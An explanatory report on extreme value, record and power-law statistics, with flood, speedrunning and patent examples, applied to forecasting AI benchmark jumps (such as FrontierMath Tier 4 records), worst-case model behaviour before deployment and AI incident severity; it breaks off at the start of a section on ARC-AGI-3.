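# Extreme value and record statistics as forecasts of AI capability jumps and incident severity

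## What extreme value, record and power-law statistics are

Extreme value theory (EVT) is the branch of statistics that models the largest values of a sample and extrapolates beyond them. Civil engineers were among its first users, because dams and sea walls have to withstand forces that nobody has yet measured. Insurers, hydrologists and financial analysts adopted it later. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, along with two related sets of methods, record statistics and power-law fitting. They want to know how large the next sudden gain in capability could be, how badly a deployed model could behave, and how much harm the worst accident could do.

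All of these uses depend on what we can learn from past data about an event larger than any in the data. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that must stand for 100 years on a coast with ten years of measurements. Safety checks on the Dutch sea defences use water levels with a return period of up to 10,000 years, according to *Extreme value analysis*, a report hosted by the World Meteorological Organization.

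Counting past events can't show how likely an unprecedented event is, because its observed frequency is zero. The forecaster needs a model for the shape of the tail, the part of the distribution that holds its rarest and largest values. Extreme value theory (EVT) provides one, based on the mathematical result that under broad conditions the far tail can take only a few shapes, whatever process produced the data. Coles concedes that extending such a model to unseen levels still takes "a leap of faith", but argues that people have to extrapolate anyway and that a method with some rationale is better than one with none.

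### Block maxima

Let F(x) be the chance that a single reading of some quantity, such as hourly sea level, is no higher than x. If n readings are independent, the chance that all of them are no higher than x is F(x) raised to the power n. Estimating F from the full data and raising it to that power magnifies small errors in the estimate. For example, if the true chance that the sea stays below some mark in a given hour is 0.9999, the chance that it stays below the mark for all 8,760 hours of a year is 42%. An estimate of 0.9998 for the hourly chance would give 17% for the year.

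EVT avoids the problem by modelling the maximum directly. Its founding theorem, which Fisher and Tippett stated first and Gnedenko later derived more rigorously, concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Shift and rescale that maximum suitably as n grows. If its distribution settles down to any limit at all (other than a single fixed value), the limit belongs to one family, the generalized extreme value distribution. For large n, therefore,

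P(maximum ≤ x) ≈ exp{ −[1 + xi (x − mu)/psi]^(−1/xi) }

wherever the square bracket is positive. Here mu sets the location, psi the spread, and the shape parameter xi the heaviness of the tail. When xi is zero the formula becomes exp{ −exp[−(x − mu)/psi] }.

The theorem does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages, which tend towards the bell curve almost regardless of what one averages. The highest tide of a decade is the highest of ten yearly maxima, so a limiting distribution for maxima has to keep its shape when one takes the maximum of several draws from it. Only the generalized extreme value family has this property, so the limit must belong to that family.

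The analyst cuts the series into blocks, usually years, keeps the largest value in each and fits the three parameters to these maxima. Analysts usually fit by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Coles explains that block length is a compromise, because the limit theorem is a poor approximation for short blocks and long blocks leave few maxima to fit. The method also wastes data, since it discards the second-highest tide of a stormy year even if that tide was higher than the maximum of every calm year.

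### Exceedances over a threshold

The alternative is to choose a high threshold u and keep every observation above it. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, presented a method of this kind for estimating the chance of future extremely large observations. The theorem behind it says that as u rises, the amounts by which observations exceed it approach the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

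P(excess > y, given that x exceeds u) ≈ [1 + xi y/sigma]^(−1/xi)

or exp(−y/sigma) when xi is zero. The two theorems stand or fall together. As Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, set out, exceedances have this limit exactly when block maxima have theirs, and xi is the same number in both. The scale sigma depends on where the threshold lies.

A forecast usually takes the form of a return level, the size that observations exceed on average once in a stated period. Suppose the process will produce N exceedances of u in that period. The return level x is then the size that one exceedance in N surpasses, so one sets the right-hand side above to 1/N and solves:

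x = u + (sigma/xi) [N^xi − 1]

When xi is zero, the formula becomes x = u + sigma ln N. In the table, the threshold u is 10 and the scale sigma is 5 throughout, and only the shape xi changes.

| Shape | Type of tail | Median exceedance | Level exceeded once in 100 exceedances | Once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xi = −0.25 | Upper limit, here at 30 | 13.2 | 23.7 | 28 |
| xi = 0 | Exponential type, no limit | 13.5 | 33 | 56 |
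| xi = 0.5 | Power law | 14.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| xi = 1 | Power law, heavier | 15 | 505 | 50,005 |

The medians in the third column hardly differ, so most exceedances carry little information about xi. Most of that information comes from the few largest observations, and the forecast depends on it almost entirely. This is the basic difficulty of the subject, and refining the fit does not remove it.

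### Power laws and infinite moments

When xi is positive the far tail follows a power law. In its pure form, above some minimum size x_min,

P(X > x) = (x/x_min)^(−alpha)

where the tail exponent alpha equals 1/xi. Doubling the size divides the chance by 2^alpha, and does so at every scale. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail.

The mean of a power law equals x_min plus the area under the exceedance probability curve beyond x_min. That area is finite only if alpha is greater than 1, in which case the mean is alpha × x_min/(alpha − 1). By the same calculation, the mean square is finite only if alpha is greater than 2, so a power law with alpha of 2 or less has infinite variance.

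Any actual set of losses has a finite average, of course. What the infinite mean implies, as Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, explains, is that this average is no guide to the next set, since one new giant can dwarf everything before it. Newman also shows how the largest of n draws grows, roughly as n^(1/alpha). With alpha at 2, a hundred times as many events bring a largest event about ten times as big. With alpha at 1 it is a hundred times as big. Newman's fit to wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations, has an alpha of 0.8, at which the factor is above 300. (Newman quotes the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one, as do Clauset and colleagues below; the figures here allow for that.)

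War deaths also show why an infinite mean can't be taken literally. Deaths per 10,000 people cannot exceed 10,000, so the power law must stop holding at some point, and the fitted line doesn't show where. Still, the largest events do dominate the total in ordinary business data. Smith and Weissman describe 393 insurance claims made by a multinational oil company over 15 years. The largest claim made up 26% of the total and the top ten made up 55%.

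### How to fit a power law and test it

A power law gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and for a long time researchers simply drew a histogram that way and measured the slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tried this on 10,000 artificial numbers with a known alpha of 1.5. One common version of the method returned 0.39, which would turn a finite mean into an infinite one, and its error bar gave no warning. They proposed a routine that has become standard:

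1. Choose the lower cutoff x_min. For each candidate, fit a power law to the data above it and measure the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). Keep the cutoff with the smallest gap.
2. Estimate alpha by maximum likelihood from the n observations above the cutoff. The answer is n divided by the sum of ln(x_i/x_min), with a standard error of about alpha/√n.
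3. Test the fit. Generate a large number of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and count the share that lie further from their own fits than the real data do from theirs. If that share, the p-value, is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
4. Compare the power law with rivals, above all the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. A likelihood ratio test shows which of the two makes the data more probable, and whether the difference could be chance.

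Researchers often skip the last step, which matters most for forecasting. Clauset and colleagues ran the routine on 24 data sets that others had proposed as power laws, including city sizes, blackouts, terrorist attacks and earthquakes. Seven failed the test of fit. Of the 17 that passed, only the frequencies of English words gave a convincing power law with no credible rival. The lognormal was especially hard to rule out, because it nearly coincides with a power law over realistic ranges. But the two have different types of tail, since the lognormal's xi is zero in the limit and all its moments are finite. Clauset and colleagues warn in a footnote that distributions nobody can tell apart within the data can give enormously different answers for large, rare events.

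Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 observations to estimate alpha reliably. With 100 or fewer, their test could not reject a power law even for data they had drawn from a lognormal or an exponential distribution, so passing the test on a small sample is weak evidence for a power law. From the 70 wars above the cutoff, they estimated an alpha of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2. Within one standard error of that estimate, a war a hundred times rarer than another could be anywhere from about 170 to 10,000 times as intense.

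### A worked example: floods at Hartford

Smith and Weissman reanalyze a classic data set, the highest flood of each year on the river at Hartford, Connecticut, from 1843 to 1934. The 92 heights range from 12 to 30 feet, and the most common is 21. Fitting the generalized extreme value distribution gives mu = 19.68 feet, psi = 3.48 feet and xi = −0.26. The standard error of xi is 0.06, so the data are fairly strong evidence that the tail has an upper limit. The estimated limit is mu − psi/xi, or 33.2 feet.

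The 100-year flood is the height that a year's maximum stays below with probability 0.99. The formula gives 29.1 feet. The 1,000-year flood is 30.9 feet, barely above the highest value in the series.

The threshold method gives the same return level. The fitted curve implies about 14.3 floods above 25 feet in a century, and a sigma of 2.11 feet at that threshold. Putting u = 25, N = 14.3, sigma = 2.11 and the same xi into the return-level formula gives 29.1 feet again.

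The usual 95% interval runs from 28.4 to 33.5 feet for the 1,000-year flood and from 28.1 to 38.3 feet for the upper limit. The upper limit can't be below 30 feet, because the river had already reached that height. The usual interval assumes symmetric errors. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs all parameter values by how well they fit, doesn't make that assumption and puts the upper limit between 30.8 and 48.6 feet.

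In March 1936, two years after the series ends, the Connecticut River at Hartford rose 8.6 feet higher than at any time in the 300 years since European settlement, according to the US Geological Survey's *Floods March 1936 Part 1 New England Rivers*. The water stood well above the fitted maximum of 33.2 feet, so anyone who had built to that central estimate would have been flooded. It also exceeded the whole interval for the 1,000-year flood. Only the Bayesian interval for the upper limit extended comfortably above the flood level. One flood cannot refute a method, but the fit had given strong evidence that an upper limit existed and a poor estimate of its height.

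### What the methods assume

The theorems above hold for independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and the estimates need enough of those draws to fall in the tail. Real data meet these conditions to varying degrees.

Observations are not independent when one cause produces several of them. The oil company's file originally held 425 claims, and the analysts merged those that seemed to come from the same event before fitting any model. This is less of a problem with yearly maxima. A storm raises the sea for many hours, but the highest tides of two different years can still be close to independent.

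Stationarity, the assumption that the process does not change over time, is harder to justify. Coles points out that a "1,000-year return level" is meaningful only if conditions stay the same, and prefers to describe it as a level with a low probability of being exceeded in a given year under current conditions. Analysts can let the model's parameters change over time, as Smith and Weissman do when they fit a rising trend to the highest sea levels at Venice between 1931 and 1981. Forecasting then also requires a forecast of the trend, which EVT does not provide.

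The large events must also arise in the same way as the smaller ones used to fit the curve. In 1993 several runners at a meeting in Beijing broke world records by wide margins, including the women's 3,000 metres record by more than 16 seconds. Direct evidence of illegal drug use became public many years later. Earlier race times could show how unusual those results were, but they contained no information about a cause that had not operated before.

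The last requirement is a threshold high enough for the limit theorem to apply, but low enough to leave sufficient exceedances to estimate xi. Both are hard to satisfy with a short history, because raising the threshold leaves fewer exceedances. Extrapolations that violated any of these conditions have sometimes been very inaccurate.

### Three quantities that forecasters want for AI

Extreme value theory (EVT) and AI research both go back about a century but have only recently begun to overlap, as de Carvalho and Richards (2026) note. Their paper, *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence*, introduces a special issue of nine articles, mainly about neural networks, regression and how extremes occur together. Applying EVT to extremes that come from AI itself is a different project, involving three quantities that fit the theory's assumptions to different degrees.

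A capability jump is a single advance much larger than the previous trend would give, as distinct from a lasting change in the trend's slope. The natural measure is the record margin, the amount by which a new best score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) beats the old one. Record statistics deal with series of this kind, in which new records become steadily rarer if only chance is at work. But AI developers build on one another's models and aim to improve them, so neither independence nor stationarity is plausible. The type of tail can also change with the scale used for scores, even when the models are the same. Raw scores cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot have a power-law tail. The log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p, has no ceiling, and on it the step from 90% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 92%.

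Forecasts of a deployed model's worst behaviour treat each prompt's elicitation probability as one observation. This is the chance that one sampled response to the prompt shows the behaviour under test. A developer may try thousands of prompts before release, but users will send vastly more, and the forecast concerns the highest elicitation probability among the users' prompts. This comes closest to the textbook case because the model can stay fixed during the test and testers can draw as many fresh prompts as their budget allows. The forecast is weakest in assuming that users' prompts, some of them from people who want the model to misbehave, come from the same distribution as the testers' prompts.

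An AI incident here means an event that a database records because an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though databases define the term differently. The harm, in deaths or money, resembles the losses that insurers study. If alpha were 1 or less, the average harm of past incidents would be almost useless for planning. The threshold method separately estimates the rate of exceedances and the distribution of their sizes, so a rising number of incidents is not evidence of a heavier tail. But a rising number does increase N in the return-level formula, and if the tail is heavy, that alone is enough to raise the expected worst case steeply.

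## What theory says about the timing and size of the next record

A record is an observation that beats every earlier one in its series. Forecasting a jump means predicting when the next record will come and by how much it will beat the current one. Under the simplest assumptions, the timing depends only on the number of attempts, and the size depends on the tail of the distribution.

### When the next record comes

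If the results in a series are independent draws from one continuous distribution, ties never occur and the nth result is a record with probability 1/n. This is because the nth result is a record exactly when it is the largest of the first n. Since the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the largest is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so it is in the last position with probability 1/n.

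The shape of the distribution plays no part in this argument. Neither does the scale, since converting scores to log-odds leaves their order unchanged.

The expected number of records in n independent draws from the same continuous distribution is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.577. A hundred draws give 5.2 records on average, 10,000 give 9.8, and a million give only 14.4. For 100 draws the standard deviation of the count is about 1.9, so ten or more records would be unusual. Krug's *Records in a changing world* also shows that records in such a series are independent events, so a recent run of them does not make another more likely. These results don't depend on which distribution the draws come from, so statisticians can test whether a series looks like random draws without knowing its distribution.

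The waits between records lengthen quickly. A record set at draw n still stands at draw m if the largest of the first m values is among the first n, which has probability n/m. The record has a 50% chance of lasting until the number of draws doubles and a 10% chance of lasting until it grows tenfold. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, prove that over a long series the draw number typically grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, from one record to the next. The mean wait for the next record is infinite because extremely long waits are just common enough to keep the average from converging.

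The mean wait for the next record is infinite because we don't know how lucky the current record was. If we knew that one draw in 1,000 would beat it, the average wait would be 1,000 draws. Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is 1/K times a random factor. For large K, that factor follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever distribution the draws come from. So there is roughly a 10% chance that the current record is lucky enough to make the true chance of beating it less than a tenth of 1/K.

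### More attempts or better attempts

Records in sport fall much more often than this. In 1975 Yang proposed a model in which the number of attempts grows, as it would if each Olympic Games drew on a larger population. The symmetry argument still applies, so the chance that the latest period contains a new record equals its share of all attempts so far. If attempts double each period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, the fourth period has 8 of the 15 attempts and a 53% chance of a record. The chance tends to one half, so records eventually come every second period on average and the waits between them stop lengthening. If attempts grow by a factor of a each period, the chance tends to 1 − 1/a.

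Krug reports that Yang put population growth between successive Games at about 8%. That growth gives each event a 7.4% chance of a new record per Games, or about one record every 54 years. Olympic records fell far more often, and Yang concluded that population growth was not the main reason.

Athletes might also have been getting better. *Embedding sequences of successive maxima in extremal processes, with applications* (Ballerini and Resnick, 1987) studies Yang's model, a model of steady improvement, and a combination of the two. With steady improvement, each result is a random draw plus an amount that rises by c every period. The chance of a record again settles at a constant above zero, provided the random part has a finite mean. A power law with alpha of 1 or less has an infinite mean, and its largest draws outpace any steady improvement.

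The constant has a simple formula when the random part follows the Gumbel distribution, the xi = 0 member of the generalized extreme value family. If the distribution has spread b, the chance of a record tends to 1 − e^(−c/b). This equals Yang's 1 − 1/a when c = b ln a, because the best of a draws from a Gumbel distribution has the same distribution as a single draw moved up by b ln a. Doubling the attempts every period therefore produces a series of period bests with the same distribution as raising the average by 0.69b every period. In this case, nobody could tell from the best results alone whether they came from more effort or better methods, however long the series.

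With other distributions, the explanations could be told apart, but mostly from the attempts that did not set a record. *On the records* (2017) compares steady drift with a widening spread of performances, which can represent growing participation. When the spread widens, successive waits between records are negatively correlated. This distinction is hard to apply to a series that contains only the records, as histories of the best benchmark score usually do. Sport offers better data. *Evolution of athletic records* (2007) uses formulas for how far records improve when performance stays constant, and finds true improvement in only 20–50% of world-record disciplines.

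Independence is doubtful when each attempt builds on the last. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews results for the random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random change that is equally likely to be up or down. The expected number of records after n steps is about √(4n/π), which is 11 for 100 steps and 113 for 10,000. If the changes are biased upward and have finite variance, records arrive at a constant rate. After each record the walk effectively restarts from the new level, so the margins of successive records have the same distribution. AI developers who build on existing models are closer to this case than to independent draws. If they always started from the best model so far instead of the latest, and the distribution of changes stayed the same, every attempt would have the same chance of a record.

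### How far a record beats the last one

For independent draws the size of the next step depends on the tail. Take an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x/s). Given that a draw has beaten the old record r, the chance that it does so by more than y is

e^(−(r + y)/s) / e^(−r/s) = e^(−y/s)

The old record has dropped out. Every record beats the last by the same average amount, s, however high the series has climbed.

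With a power law it is the ratio that stays the same. Given that a new record has occurred, the chance that it is at least k times the old one is

(kr)^(−alpha) / r^(−alpha) = k^(−alpha)

If alpha is 1, a new record has a 50% chance of being at least double the old one and a 10% chance of being at least ten times as large. If alpha is 2, those chances fall to 25% and 1%. Since the nth draw is a record with probability 1/n, it is at least k times the old record with probability k^(−alpha)/n. Between the 100th draw and the 1,000th, the expected number of records is 2.3, and if alpha is 2, the expected number that at least double the previous record is about 0.6.

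When the distribution has an upper limit, the increases from one record to the next tend to get smaller. If its tail follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) with negative xi, each new record closes, on average, a fixed share of the remaining gap to the limit, |xi|/(1 + |xi|). For xi = −0.25, the share is one fifth. If the limit is 30 and the record is 20, the next record will average 22. If it is 22, the one after that will average 23.6.

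Steps between records can also shrink when the distribution has no upper limit. When draws follow a bell curve and the current record is three standard deviations above the mean, the next record is higher by 0.28 standard deviations on average. At five standard deviations, the average step is 0.19. The bell curve and the lognormal both have xi = 0, but the lognormal's steps grow. An estimate of xi near zero is therefore not enough to predict whether the next step will tend to be larger or smaller than the last.

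These results also depend on the choice of scale. Taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential tail, and constant ratios between records into constant differences. Benchmark scores close to 100% behave similarly. If the chance of exceeding a score p falls as a power of 1 − p, the gaps between successive records shrink in percentage points but stay about equal in log-odds.

A benchmark with a maximum score can stop producing records while models are still improving, because its scores move in fixed steps. A test with 500 questions, for example, cannot register a gain smaller than 0.2 percentage points. Wergen shows that rounding eventually suppresses new records when there is an upper limit, but hardly affects the record rate when the tail is a power law.

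Wergen also describes a way to detect a heavy tail from very few observations. The analyst shuffles the data, adds an artificial upward drift and counts how often one record immediately follows another. Tails heavier than exponential produce more of these pairs than would occur if records were independent, and lighter tails produce fewer. The method has detected heavy tails in sets of fewer than 64 observations, though when the review was written nobody had thoroughly compared it with the standard methods. It needs all the observations, including those that set no record.

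### Innovation as a search for records

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain long-run growth. In the United States, research employment rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) explains this by treating each new idea as a random draw. In the model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product, so each patent is a record.

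An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), derives this result. By the 1/n law, the rate of patenting is proportional to current research divided by the stock of all past research. If research grows at 4% a year, the stock eventually grows at 4% too, and the ratio stops changing. A growing number of researchers then produces a constant flow of patents. This holds for any continuous distribution of ideas.

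For productivity to grow at a constant rate as well, the average patent must always bring the same percentage improvement. Kortum proves that percentage improvements keep the same distribution at every level only if ideas follow a power law. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of the research stock divided by alpha. Econometric estimates of 1/alpha were generally below 0.1, so alpha would be above 10 and fewer than one patent in 1,000 would double a product's quality. With such values, however, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth, so the model explains the trends much better than the amount of growth.

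Jones shows that productivity can grow exponentially without a power law if the number of draws grows fast enough. In this model, ideas are recipes, and each recipe can include or leave out any of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. With an exponential tail, the best of K draws grows like ln K, so the best of 2^N recipes grows in proportion to N. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too. The table compares this with other tails.

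| Tail of a single draw | Average step to the next record | Growth of the best of K draws | Number of draws needed for steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha above 1 | Proportional to the current record | K^(1/alpha) | Exponential |
| Exponential | Constant | ln K | 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
| Bell curve | Slowly shrinking | √(ln K) | 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
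| Upper limit | A share of the remaining gap | Approaches the limit | No number is enough |

Kortum's and Jones's models can produce the same smooth growth curve but imply very different jumps, so a steady trend is not evidence about the size of the jumps that could interrupt it. In Kortum's model, the chance that a new record at least doubles the previous best is always 2^(−alpha), where alpha is the Pareto tail exponent. In Jones's model with an exponential tail, that chance is about 1 in K, where K is the number of combinations tried. If all combinations of 100 ingredients have been tried, the chance is about 1 in 10^30, and the average record improves on the last by 1.4%.

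Counting records can help decide between the two. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of ideas that beat the best existing one, while Jones's implies a growing flow of small improvements. US inventors received around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model requires. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones also cites a count of "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers identified from their text. The count rose more than twentyfold over about a century, though it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980.

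This evidence favours Jones, but not decisively. Changes in patent law may have altered what a patent represents, as Jones acknowledges. The model also treats recipes as independent draws even when they share most of their ingredients. And it implies that percentage differences in productivity between products fade over time, so the lasting differences that economists observe need another explanation.

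### Whether the search model can be tested

Erdil and Sevilla, who worked at the research group Epoch, object to using this kind of model for records. It predicts that if attempts arrive at a constant rate, the time between records should grow by a factor of about e with each new record. They examined world records in speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible, and the best scores on machine learning benchmarks. In both, the time between records was roughly constant or grew slowly. They thought the mismatch was too plain to need a statistical test.

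The arithmetic supports them, since each of their 25 speedrunning categories had at least 50 world records, and it would take about 3 × 10^21 random draws to expect that many. The benchmark counts are weaker evidence. The longest benchmark series had 14 record results, the average number that about 700,000 draws would produce, and that many draws is conceivable if every configuration a researcher tries counts as one. The spacing of the records is harder to reconcile with random draws. Krug shows that if such draws have just produced a record, the previous one should on average have come only halfway through the whole history.

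The model can still work if the number of attempts grows, as Jones assumes. Erdil and Sevilla reply that a model free to vary both the sampling rate and the tail can fit any series of records. They are right, because one can choose the number of attempts to match the time between records, then choose a tail to match their heights. Such a fit explains nothing about the past and gives no reason to trust the model's forecast. Erdil and Sevilla instead relate the size of each improvement directly to the number of previous records.

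The objection is much weaker when someone counts the attempts separately, because the model can then be tested and fail. Yang used an outside estimate of population growth, and the model of growing attempts failed to explain the Olympic records. Kortum used figures for research employment, which made the predicted flow of patents precise enough for Jones to challenge it with later data. An equivalent test for AI benchmarks would need a count of serious attempts, including the many that nobody published. Without that count, the search model cannot reliably predict the date of the next record.

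The result about size is easier to apply. Under a fixed power law, the ratio of each record to the last has the same distribution however many attempts came between them, so one can estimate alpha from the records alone by applying the usual maximum likelihood formula to these ratios. If 13 ratios gave an alpha of 2, the chance that the next record is at least double the last would range from 17% to 37% within one standard error of that estimate.

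That calculation assumes that new methods do not change the tail and that every record becomes public. Suppose alpha is 2 and a laboratory publishes only every second record it sets internally. Each published margin then combines two steps, so the chance that a published record is at least double the previous published one rises from 25% to 60%, although the underlying progress is the same.

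## Records on AI benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla tried to forecast the size of the next record on AI benchmarks, in what they believed was the first study of its kind for machine learning. They developed their method on speedrunning records because each benchmark had too few records. Their data came from the 100 most popular games on the sport's main website in October 2022 and contained 1,731 world records in 25 categories.

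### How improvements shrink

Let R(t) be the time of the t-th world record in a category. The model is

ln ln[R(t)/R(t+1)] = a + b ln t + e

The inner logarithm measures the relative improvement from one record to the next. The typical improvement is therefore proportional to t^b, and e is a random error that follows a bell curve. In the model, each category has its own a and b, drawn from bell curves that all categories share. With this random-effects model, data from the other categories help estimate a and b for a category with few records.

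Over the first 50 records of each category, b averaged −0.93, so doubling the number of past records nearly halves the typical improvement. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records alone and predicted the sizes of the 1,481 improvements that followed. The mean L2 error was 3.20%, against 3.33% for a baseline that always predicts no improvement. L2 error gives extra weight to large misses, and most of it came from a few large improvements that no model predicted well. The gap was wider in mean absolute error, 0.59% against 0.77%.

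For machine learning they collected 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks from Papers with Code, a website that gathered published results, up to November 2021. All the scores lay between 0% and 100%, so they measured improvements in log-odds:

ln[L(t+1) − L(t)] = a + b ln t + e

Here L(t) is the log-odds of the t-th record score. They kept the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, set aside the last improvement on each, and fitted the model to the remaining 967 improvements. They estimated b at −0.57 (standard error 0.06), so doubling the number of records cuts the typical step by about a third.

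The model predicted the missing improvements with a mean L2 error of 16.9%, against 24.0% for the no-change baseline. That baseline is easy to beat because every target was a record that had occurred, so a forecast of no improvement was bound to be wrong. A version in which steps shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, and Erdil and Sevilla concluded that they could not tell from their data which form of decay was right.

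The choice matters for their claim that the benchmarks were far from saturation. If steps shrink as t^b with b above −1, their sum has no limit and scores can approach 100%. If b is below −1, or if the decay is exponential, the sum is finite and progress stalls at some ceiling. The estimate of −0.57 is well above −1, but it is evidence against a ceiling only if the decay follows a power law.

An earlier paper by Sevilla and Jonathan Lindbloom, *A Bayesian model of records* (2022), forecasts athletic records by treating attempts as random draws from a Gumbel distribution. Erdil and Sevilla show that a similar model is a special case of theirs. When b is exactly −1, improvements shrink as they would if the logarithms of the times followed a Gumbel distribution. The earlier model applied the Gumbel distribution to the times themselves, and Erdil and Sevilla accept that the earlier results may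 need revision.

### How large a jump the fit implies

Jumps depend on the error term e, which has a standard deviation of about 1 on a natural-log scale. About 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of the centre, which here means within a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The 95% range for the next step therefore runs from about 1/7.4 of the typical step to 7.4 times it, and the top of the range is about 55 times the bottom.

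Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement several times the recent norm occurs about once in fifty records, because about 2% of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above the centre. For a benchmark's first improvement, the fitted median step is 0.21 log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 55%. A step 7.4 times as large would raise it from 50% to 83%.

A check of the forecast against the actual errors found that roughly 2% were off by a factor of at least 7.4, as the bell curve predicts. This supports the model only for moderately large jumps, because 2% of 967 improvements is about 19, and anything much rarer lies outside the data. The model assumes lognormal steps, which gives a step at least 100 times the norm a chance of about 1 in 500,000. A power law with an alpha of 2 that matched the lognormal at 7.4 times the norm would give 1 in 8,000.

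The model also leaves out trend breaks, in which slow progress in a game suddenly becomes fast. Only a few of the 25 speedrunning series contained a break and none seemed to contain two, so Erdil and Sevilla had too little data to test any model of trend breaks. Their range for the next step assumes that the old trend continues, the assumption most in doubt when someone asks about a sudden change in AI.

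### FrontierMath Tier 4

Records set since 2021 can test the model on data that was not used to fit it. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI announced the tier in July 2025, the best score was 6.25%, by OpenAI's o4-mini, according to the Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

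Models set several smaller records between those dates. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, one problem ahead of its nearest rival, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the test with a corrected version, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

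| Model | Version of the test | Problems solved | Log-odds | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Old | 3 of 48 | −2.71 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | Old | 6 of 48 | −1.95 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Old | 9 of 48 | −1.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Old | 15 of 48 | −0.79 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 18 of 48 | −0.51 | 0.28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 36 of 41 | 1.97 | Not comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 40 of 41 | 3.69 | 1.72 |

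The four steps on the old version add up to 2.2 log-odds. Erdil and Sevilla's fit gives an average total of about 1.1 for the first four improvements on a new benchmark. The observed total is about twice that, which is well inside the model's wide range, and none of the four steps reached 7.4 times its predicted median.

Each step is also very uncertain. With 48 problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score had a standard error of six percentage points, and a record score is more likely than others to be partly due to luck. A count of the problems that any model has ever solved is less sensitive to one lucky run. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had together solved 13 problems, and the best single model had solved nine. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four new ones. The record therefore rose from nine to 15 partly because one model could now solve problems that earlier models had solved only separately.

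Much of the jump from 38% to 88%, which looks like the largest in the series, came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so only 31 of the original 50 needed no change. If no answer to a faulty problem could count as correct, the highest possible score on the old version was about 62%, so 38% was much closer to the maximum than it appeared.

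One model's scores on both versions allow a rough correction. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% when Epoch AI fixed the problems, a rise of 1.6 log-odds. The total rise from o4-mini to GPT-6 Astra was 6.4 log-odds, so about a quarter of it came from the fixes.

The last step, from 36 problems to 40, also looks larger in log-odds than the evidence warrants. Near 100%, one problem can change the log-odds by 0.7, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. The standard error of the step is about 1.1. GPT-5.6 Sol also appeared between the two models, so the step may combine two smaller ones. The reporter henry (2026) wrote in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that some model had solved every problem in the tier by late September. The test could then produce no more records of that kind.

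Forecasters did not expect this. Earlier in 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. They were wrong partly about AI and partly about the test, since a 90% score may have been impossible before the correction.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows rapid progress more clearly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as the third in a series of tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. A model has to play simple grid games without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

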